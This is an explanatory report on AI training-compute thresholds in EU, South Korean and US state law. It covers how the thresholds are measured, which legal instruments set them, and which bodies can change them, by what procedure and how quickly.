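# Changing AI Compute Thresholds by Administrative Action: Delegated Power and Its Limits

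## What compute thresholds are and who can change them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a rule, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on legal duties. The European Union, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) use compute thresholds to identify a small group of very capable general-purpose models. Depending on the jurisdiction, developers of these models must publish a safety framework, assess the risk of catastrophe, report serious incidents or submit to audits. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the other four jurisdictions.

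Compute thresholds become outdated quickly, and different bodies have the power to change them. California's legislature kept that power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the EU threshold under the supervision of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. South Korea's government can change its threshold by amending a decree. Whether a change requires a legislature to act depends heavily on the kind of legal instrument that sets the threshold.

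### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. US laws also count integer operations.

FLOP is a quantity of operations, while FLOP/s is a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. 20,000 of these chips would take about half a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, and longer in practice, since real training runs do not sustain the rated speed.

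A developer can estimate the total from two design choices: the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (the short fragments of text that the model learns from). For the standard kind of language model the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

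6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is well over the EU's threshold and about a third of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on roughly 42 trillion tokens.

The formula covers pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data. Developers then refine the model, such as by fine-tuning it on selected examples, and both the EU and California add that later work to the total. Heim and Koessler would have left it out. In the cases they knew, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training compute and at most about 14%, and outside developers often repeat it many times on the same model. Their figures predate the large reinforcement-learning runs behind newer reasoning models, so leaving out the later stages would now matter more. When the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal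 research group, published *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the field had no agreed method of measuring compute, and the choice of method can determine whether the law applies to a model close to the threshold.

### Why legislators chose this quantity

Legislators care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a rough proxy for it. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires a model to test, and counting users requires a released one.

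California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "frontier developer" to include a person who has only begun to train a model but intends to use enough computing power to exceed the law's compute threshold. A developer can therefore know whether the law covers it before training ends.

Compute thresholds have other practical advantages. A company that rents out chips can check a developer's compute figure without seeing the model's design, and large training runs cost so much that the duties fall mostly on firms able to bear them. Still, a high-compute model may be harmless and a smaller one may be dangerous. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models for attention, then use closer tests to decide what safeguards each model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI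 Governance* reaches the same view and adds that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

### A definition or a presumption

The American state laws include the compute threshold in their definitions. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A developer cannot exempt a model above the threshold by showing that it is harmless, and no official can extend the law to a model below it, however capable. SB 53 also reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

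New York and Illinois now use much the same template as California. New York's RAISE Act at first also had a $100 million floor for computing costs and covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs. The state dropped both features in March 2026 in favour of California's wording, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which keeps closely to California's definitions and thresholds but also requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

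The EU uses its compute threshold differently, as a rebuttable presumption. The regulated class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (systemic-risk model), defined as a model with "high-impact capabilities" measured against the most advanced models of the day. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, but the provider may rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission may also designate a model based on its capabilities, which means placing that one model in the regulated class even if its training compute is below the threshold. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, finds no such power in the California and New York laws.

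This difference affects how much harm an outdated threshold does. In the EU, the threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof, and officials can correct a bad result for a single model. In California, an outdated threshold continues to apply to every developer until the legislature amends the statute.

South Korea has a third arrangement, in which meeting the compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be covered. Its draft decree applied to AI systems with cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP that also met further conditions, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. The government later said it would keep the draft largely unchanged.

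### The two ways a threshold ages

When President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado says the first to do so was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, and cites a forecast of more than 200 such models by 2030. As chips get cheaper and training runs grow, a threshold that legislators set to cover a handful of the largest models comes to cover many ordinary ones, some from much smaller firms.

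Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. Distillation has a similar effect because the small model gains abilities produced by another developer's training compute. Reasoning models also do much of their computing while answering questions, which a count of training compute leaves out.

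A threshold that has come to cover harmless models needs to be raised, while one that has come to miss dangerous models needs to be lowered. LawAI, commenting on a draft report about frontier AI policy in California, pointed out that a threshold may err in both directions at once. No single new number can then fix it, because any increase that exempts a harmless model may also exempt a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler do not think the right direction for a change is obvious even in principle, because it depends partly on factors outside the model, such as how many malicious actors could use it and how well society could withstand an attack.

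Recent American proposals differ on where the threshold should start and which way it may need to move. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, starts at 10^26 and would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed starting at 10^25 and expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, which would leave a fixed threshold too high. Its June 2026 framework would spare smaller firms by covering only developers that also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. When a draft bill by Anthropic circulated in October, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that its 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according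 to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

### The instruments and who can reverse them

A compute threshold can appear in several kinds of legal instrument, which are ranked by authority. A lower-ranked instrument may add detail to a higher-ranked one or apply it, but may not contradict it.

Statutes rank highest, below only the constitution or the EU treaties. Only the legislature can rewrite a statute, though a court can strike it down. In the US, a new statute normally also needs the signature of the governor or president. California's earlier attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Changing even one digit in a statute requires the same process as passing a new one.

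A delegated rule is made by an executive body under delegated power, which is authority from the legislature to make or change binding rules on a stated subject. In the EU, the Commission adopts delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. American agencies issue regulations, usually after notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers them. South Korea uses enforcement decrees. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* describes the decree as settling the matters that the AI Basic Act delegates. The body that made a delegated rule can amend it by the same procedure. The legislature can override the rule or take back the power, and a court can annul a rule that goes beyond the delegation.

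An executive order is a US president's instruction to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, but it must rest on powers the president already has from the Constitution or a statute, and any successor can revoke it with a signature. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on returning to office in January 2025, so its 10^26 reporting threshold lasted less than fifteen months.

Guidance ranks lower still. An agency uses it to explain how it reads the law, and can rewrite or withdraw it without a legislature. Guidance cannot replace a number in a statute, though it can affect how developers count compute towards that number. An individual decision, such as an EU designation, ranks lowest and binds one provider for one model. The authority that made the decision can withdraw it, and the provider can challenge it in court.

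The figure 10^26 has thus appeared in three legal instruments, and how long it lasts in each depends on who can change it. It remains in California's law until the legislature changes it and in South Korea's decree until the government amends it, while in Biden's order it lasted until the next president took office.

A statute that sets a compute threshold can also give an agency a role in changing it. The weakest role is advisory, and California's Department of Technology has only that. A 2025 federal bill would go further by letting the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise, but not lower, the threshold would require no such vote, and the Commission can move the EU figure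 in either direction.

The state thresholds may lose their legal effect if Congress enacts the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors' summary of the bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of its preemption clause, which would displace state rules on the same subject with federal law. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is enacted by then.

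The table gives the main thresholds in force or under proposal in early December 2026. For each of them, which changes need a legislature?

| Law or bill | Threshold | Status | Who wrote the number | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | In force | Parliament and Council | Commission, by delegated act, unless Parliament or Council objects |
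| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further conditions | In force since 22 January 2026 | Government | Government, by amending the decree |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force | Legislature | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Enacted; amended March 2026 | Legislature | Legislature |
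| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | General Assembly | General Assembly |
| US FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Bill in House committees | Sponsors in the House | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, upward only; otherwise Congress |
| US bill of 2025 (Energy Department) | More than 10^26 operations | Bill, not enacted | Sponsors in Congress | Congress, including by approving the Energy Secretary's proposal |

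## Laws that keep the number in the statute and laws that leave it to a decree

California, New York and Illinois wrote the threshold of 10^26 operations into their statutes and told a state agency to report on whether the law needs updating. South Korea's National Assembly passed a statute with no figure and left the government to set one by presidential decree. California's legislators considered two intermediate designs in 2024 and 2025, but neither became law.

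### Agencies that can only recommend

Under section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and "make recommendations about whether and how to update" three definitions (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). These are "frontier model", which contains the compute threshold, "frontier developer", which depends on it, and "large frontier developer", which contains the $500 million revenue test. The department must submit its first report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and report every year after that. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for this duty.

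The department must weigh five factors. The first two are similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The other three are whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These three favour training compute over a test of dangerous capabilities, because such a test needs a finished model. The department therefore has more freedom to recommend a different number than a different kind of measure.

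The clause also requires the department to align with any definition in federal law, to the extent that this fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress enacted a different figure and left the state laws in force, the department would normally have to recommend the federal one. The Legislature could still ignore the recommendation, because section 22757.14 does not require it to hold a vote or even a hearing.

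The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on each of the three definitions, but the department said it would review only those received before 1 June 2026. The first report will include evidence about models released since then only if the department finds it another way.

New York and Illinois have looser clauses than California. New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, whose annual reports from January 2028 must include "recommended updates to this article, if any", according to the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, enrolled as Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires "recommended updates to this Act, if any" by 1 January 2029, two years after the law takes effect.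 The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must prepare them in consultation with the attorney general. Neither clause mentions the definition of a frontier model, so either body could comply for years without examining the 10^26 threshold, which California's department must do.

New York's office has one power that California's department lacks. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office almost certainly cannot use this power to change the compute threshold. Section 1420(9) puts 10^26 in the statute, and a regulation cannot override a statute. The additional requirements in section 1429 concern what developers report or publish, not which developers the law covers. Section 1422(7) also sends recommended updates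 to the governor and legislative leaders, which would be odd if the office could make the changes itself.

The office could probably write rules on how to count training compute. The definition includes compute used for "other material modifications" to an earlier model, but the Act does not define "material". A rule on that point could determine whether the law applies to a model near the threshold.

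SB 315 has no general rulemaking clause, but it lets the Illinois agency designate federal rules that a developer may follow instead of the Act's own, if those rules are substantially equivalent and include independent audits. A designation does not change which developers the Act covers.

Because three legislatures each control their own threshold, the thresholds can diverge. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. Section 22757.14 requires California's department to look at federal and international thresholds but does not mention those of other states. If California raised its figure to 10^27 and the others did not, California's law would no longer cover a developer with a model at 3 × 10^26, but the other two laws would. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 also provided only for annual recommendations,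 starting in 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The same sponsors' FRONTIER Act replaced that with a power to raise the threshold but not lower it.

### California's two attempts at a movable number

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated "covered models" and let the legislature and an agency each set part of the definition. Until 2027, a model would have been covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. From 1 January 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure, while the $100 million floor stayed in the statute. The agency would have had to update the definition by regulation every year, according to the bill's digest on Legiplex, a legislation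 tracker. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the 10^26 figure would have applied until the agency acted.

The bill divided power over the thresholds for fine-tuned versions of covered models in the same way. These thresholds started at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, and the agency could have changed only the number of operations.

Because a model had to exceed both limits, the cost floor restricted what the agency could do with the compute figure. If T is the agency's figure and p is the price of one operation, the bill would have covered a model only if:

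training compute > the larger of T and ($100 million ÷ p)

Suppose 10^18 operations cost $1.50. A training run of 10^26 operations then costs $150 million, and the $100 million floor pays for about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The agency could have brought more models under the law by lowering its compute threshold from 10^26 to 6.7 × 10^25. Lowering it further would have added none, because models trained with less compute would have cost less than $100 million.

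If the price of compute then halves, the same 10^26 run costs $75 million and the law no longer covers it. The cost floor is now equivalent to 1.3 × 10^26 operations, so the agency cannot bring the model back under the law by changing the compute figure. It can still exempt more models by setting that figure above 1.3 × 10^26.

The agency could thus have exempted expensive but ordinary models as training runs grew. The cost floor protected developers with small budgets from the agency, and only a new statute could have removed it. But the design had no good way to cover a cheap model with dangerous abilities. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 did, because it also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. That test would have kept up with improvements in algorithms without agency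 action. The Assembly removed it and added the cost floor after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it in 2025 with SB 53, which at first also had a definition that could be changed by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July version, which covered "large developers" and defined them using a threshold of 10^26 operations until 2027. After that, the attorney general would have defined the term by regulation. This power was broader than the one in SB 1047 because the attorney general could have rewritten the whole definition, not just one number in it.

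The attorney general could not bring in less well-resourced developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, without new legislation. If such developers seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to send the Legislature a proposal. The attorney general could therefore have lowered the figure to keep up with more efficient training at the leading companies, but not to reach a small firm that had copied a leading model's abilities.

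The power had been removed from the bill by September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, which also included dropping mandatory audits and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Wiener told the committee on 11 September that the Department of Technology would recommend changes to the Legislature instead (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Adam Billen of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, credited the final amendments to negotiations with stakeholders and the governor's administration, but nobody at the hearing explained what was wrong with this power.

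The five factors now in section 22757.14 are nearly the same as those the attorney general would have had to weigh, so the Legislature kept most of the analysis but removed the authority to act on it. The old limit is still reflected in one of SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom wrote in his veto message on SB 1047 that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", but the law he signed a year later can do so only if the Legislature passes another bill.

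### South Korea's decree

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety duties on AI businesses whose systems reach a threshold of cumulative training compute. The article leaves the threshold to a presidential decree and sets no range for it. The businesses must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

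The figure of 10^26 FLOP first appeared in the ministry's drafts of September 2025. According to Chambers' summary, Article 23(1) of the draft decree requires the minister to publish the further criteria that a system must meet, and to set them in light of the state of AI technology and the degree of risk. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy that runs from the Act to the decree, then to ministerial notices and finally to guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but they offer three ways to work out training compute: theoretical estimates, statistical methods and hardware logs.

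The minister can change the criteria in a notice without amending the decree. Narrower criteria would exempt some systems above 10^26 FLOP from the safety duties, and wider criteria would cover them again. The minister cannot use the notice to cover systems below 10^26 FLOP, because the draft decree required a system to meet both the compute threshold and the notice's criteria. Covering those systems would require amending the decree.

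The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024 but did not vote on the decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT opened a formal 40-day comment period on the draft decree on 12 November 2025, according to Asia Business Daily. The president signed it on 21 January 2026 as Presidential Decree No. 36053, and it took effect the next day together with the Act, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The signature came 70 days after the comment period opened. The ministry also promised not to impose administrative fines for at least the first year.

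*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, argues that the ministry used its freedom to keep the law narrow. It notes that the ministry set the threshold at ten times the EU's and declined to use a separate power to add to the list of high-risk uses. When the draft appeared in September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no domestic or foreign model yet met the standard. That report is hard to reconcile with Maldonado's account that Grok 3 had passed 10^26 seven months earlier, unless the ministry relied on a different estimate or on the additional criteria. In either case, the government started with a threshold that it believed would not apply to anyone.

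*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, counts compute thresholds among the Act's "blunt obligations". The government could use its delegated power to answer part of that criticism by raising the number or tightening the criteria. It could not replace training compute with a capability test, because Article 32 makes training compute the measure and only the National Assembly can change that. The Assembly has already shown that it can amend the Act quickly. The official version held by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) carries a promulgation date of 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect.

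### The constitutional test in South Korea

Article 75 of the South Korean Constitution lets the president issue decrees on "matters delegated to him by Act with the scope specifically defined". The Constitutional Court treats this as a ban on blanket delegation. The statute must set the basic content and limits of the decree, so that a reader can predict the decree's general outline from the statute. The Court demands more detail where a decree restricts rights, and still more where it defines crimes. It demands less where the decree grants benefits, or where the facts are varied or likely to change often.

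The Court applied this approach in case 90Hun-Ka27, decided in February 1991. The Education Act had made three years of middle school compulsory but left the government to introduce them in stages, by presidential decree. The statute did not fix which areas would come first or when the rest would follow. The Court upheld the statute because the legislature had decided the essentials, that middle school would be compulsory and for how long, and could leave the timing and reach of each stage to the executive.

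Article 32 has much in common with that clause. The National Assembly decided who owes the duties, what the duties are and which quantity triggers them, and left the government to set a technical figure. The relevant facts change about as fast as any a legislature deals with. The sanctions are administrative fines, so the Court's strictest standard, which applies to criminal penalties, does not apply here.

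The case against Article 32 is that a reader of the Act cannot predict the number even roughly. A decree could have set 10^23 or 10^26, a thousandfold difference, and a developer could not have known from the article which to expect. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the Act offers "scant detail" on the scope of its obligations. Article 2 gives the executive more guidance. As translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, it lists the fields in which AI counts as high-impact and lets a decree add others only if they significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. Article 32 has no comparable standard for choosing a figure. Unlike the Education Act, it also imposes burdens on private companies, and the Court expects more precision from laws that do so.

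A later decision strengthens this objection. In May 1999, in case 98Hun-Ba70, the Court considered a statute that let the public broadcaster KBS set the television licence fee with a minister's approval. It held that the amount of the fee and the range of people who had to pay it were essential matters that the National Assembly had to decide itself. A compute threshold similarly determines which companies owe safety duties. The government's best reply is that the licence fee fell on most households and legislators could easily set it, while the compute threshold concerns a few large developers and needs technical revision.

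Article 32 would probably survive, mainly because the Court has accepted that statutes on fast-changing subjects can be less specific. There is still a real risk that it would not, even with a moderate threshold of 10^26, because the test concerns what the statute allows, not how moderately the government has used it. A low figure would only give more developers a reason to sue. The National Assembly could remove most of the doubt by adding a range, or a few factors that the government must consider, much as California did for its Department of Technology.

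The Court lets a decree leave part of a delegated matter to a minister if the decree first settles the outline, and the draft did name two considerations for the minister's additional criteria, technology and risk. But Article 32 delegates a standard for training compute, and these criteria are not a standard for compute. Developers have little reason to object to a condition that releases them from duties. A stronger objection would come from someone who thinks the government exempted systems that the National Assembly meant to regulate.

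### One finding, followed to a binding change

Suppose that in December 2026 the responsible agencies in all these places accept that the threshold should be 10^27 instead of the outdated 10^26. The table shows what would happen next in each system, assuming that everyone agrees and that the American legislatures wait for the reports their statutes require. It includes SB 1047 as if it had become law.

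| System | Next formal step | Who must approve | Likely date of a binding change |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Ministry publishes an amendment to the decree | State Council (the cabinet) deliberates; president signs | About March 2027 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Agency proposes a regulation | Government Operations Agency | During 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Department's report, due 1 January 2027 | Both houses and the governor | 1 January 2028 |
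| New York RAISE Act | Office's first report, January 2028 | Both houses and the governor | During 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Agency's first report, due 1 January 2029 | Both houses and the governor | By 1 January 2030 |

The South Korean date is realistic. The ministry announced another amendment to the same decree on 21 May 2026 and planned to bring it into force on 21 July, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. That amendment covered groups that need help using AI, a less contentious subject than a compute threshold, but it had to go through the same procedure.

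The California date is based on a bill passing in the 2027 session and taking effect on the following 1 January, as ordinary Californian statutes do. With a two-thirds vote, the bill could take effect immediately. A failed bill or a veto would delay the change by at least another year.

Legislators do not have to wait for the reports, and they can act quickly when they agree. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act were introduced on 8 January 2026 and became law on 27 March, according to Legiplex. That took 78 days, compared with 70 for South Korea's decree. But the governor and legislative leaders had already agreed on the terms, which would not be the case for a disputed number. The systems therefore differ mainly in how many people can stop a change, and less in how long the procedure takes.

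In the meantime, developers would face different rules for the same model. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in spring 2027 would be exempt from South Korea's safety duties but still have to comply in all three states. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027, so this would affect more than one or two companies.

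Lowering the figure to 10^25 would involve the same procedures but different obstacles. Under SB 1047, the agency could have adopted the new figure, but the cost floor would still have excluded any model that cost $100 million or less to train. In South Korea, the government could again make the change in about two or three months, but newly covered developers could then challenge it in court, arguing that Article 32 gave the government too little guidance.

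## The European Commission's power to amend the threshold

Amending the AI Act normally requires the legislative procedure, but the European Commission's FAQ on the Act lists the threshold of 10^25 FLOP among the exceptions. Since January 2025, governments, companies and researchers have asked the Commission to use its power to amend the threshold, but it had not done so as of early December 2026.

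### The wording of Article 51(3)

A single sentence in Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission this power. Under it, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to "amend the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" in light of technological developments, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art".

"Shall adopt" normally expresses a duty. Other parts of the Act use weaker language. Article 52(4), for example, only empowers the Commission to update the criteria for designating individual models. The Commission has described its role both as a power and as a duty. In March 2025, the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* stated that the Commission "may update the threshold". The *General FAQ* on its later guidelines states that the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary",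 which is closer to the wording of the Act.

The reference to "thresholds" in paragraphs 1 and 2 is puzzling because only paragraph 2 contains a number, 10^25. Paragraph 1 lists two alternative conditions for regulation: high-impact capabilities and designation by the Commission.

The reference to paragraph 1 may be a drafting slip, in which case the Commission can amend only the figure in paragraph 2. Alternatively, the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" may be a threshold, which the Commission could express as a test score. A broader reading would let the Commission rewrite the two conditions. That would come close to redefining the regulated class, and Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) reserves a law's essential elements to the legislature. The second reading seems the most plausible, because it gives the words some effect and fits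 the mention of benchmarks in the same sentence. The Commission's March 2025 document also suggests that the Commission has some flexibility and could change the value, introduce additional thresholds or do both.

"Supplementing" a law means adding detail without changing its text. Paragraph 1 requires capabilities to be evaluated using "indicators and benchmarks" but does not name any. The Commission could specify which tests count and what results show high-impact capabilities. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

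The "state of the art" changes over time. Because the Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, the Commission has to estimate how much training compute a model needs to keep up with them, rather than how much makes a model dangerous. Article 51(3) does not limit the direction of a change, so the Commission can raise or lower the threshold.

The only condition on the timing of an amendment is that it be made "when necessary." Recital 111 calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and provides for adjustments over time, but neither the recital nor the article sets a date for the first adjustment.

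### From a draft to a new number

Article 97 sets out the procedure, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* reproduces with its 2026 amendments. The Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on the delegation at least nine months before the period ends, so by about 1 November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends, by about 1 May 2029.

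Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state, who advise on the draft but do not vote on it. The Commission also normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback. After adopting the act, it must notify the Parliament and the Council simultaneously.

The two institutions then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three months. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both tell the Commission they will not object.

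Either the Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting, but the required majorities are high. Article 290 TFEU requires a majority of all members of the Parliament, currently 361 of 720, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against objecting. In July 2022, 278 members voted to object to a delegated act that classified some gas and nuclear investments as sustainable. The objection failed because it needed 353 votes at the time. The Council needs the support of at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so eight governments can prevent an objection by declining to support it.

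Neither the Parliament nor the Council can replace the Commission's threshold with its own. If the Commission proposed 10^26 and most members of the Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25, they could only accept 10^26 or reject it and keep 10^25.

Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, by the same majorities. Revocation normally takes effect the day after publication, but it does not undo delegated acts already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and the Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until the EU passed a new law.

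The table gives the shortest realistic timetable for a draft that is ready for consultation. Article 97 fixes only the objection period, and the other times are estimates.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Expert consultation and public feedback | 2 months |
| Internal approval, translation, adoption and notification | 1 month |
| Objection period | 3 months |
| Publication and entry into force | Less than 1 month |
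| Total | 6 to 7 months |

Extending the objection period would bring the total to 9 or 10 months, while early clearance by both institutions could save several weeks. If the Commission had a draft ready in December 2026, the new threshold could apply in June or July 2027. That is a few months later than the estimate for a change to South Korea's decree and about six months earlier than the estimate for California. Choosing the threshold takes further time, and the Commission has asked its Joint Research Centre for technical work on classifying models.

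### Two years of requests

France was the first to ask for a change. In a document dated 20 January 2025, it urged the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin. According to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), the same document called for a pause in new EU legislation. A delegated act would have suited both aims, because the Commission could change the threshold without reopening the rest of the Act.

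In the same month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a model that it said had cost far less to train than rival models. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then told Pinsent Masons (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities could be reached with less compute. The first development is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. Regnier said that the threshold should be adjusted over time, but did not say in which direction.

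*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to speed up the delegated act and raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before August 2025. It argued that the 10^25 threshold covered models less capable than those the legislators had intended to cover.

By July 2025, the Commission planned to brief member states on updating the threshold at the 18 September meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives discuss the Act. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission preferred to keep the matter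 separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 with the threshold still at 10^25. In February 2026, MLex, a regulatory news service, obtained an internal Commission document on plans for the year. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), the document tentatively scheduled a delegated act to revise the threshold that year. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the document gave low priority to the qualitative criteria for designating systemic-risk models, which would accompany the new threshold.

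By 9 April, the Commission had still not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months. In June, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published an FAQ on how the threshold works, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

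The Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July. The Omnibus amended many parts of the AI Act, including Article 97, but left Article 51 unchanged.

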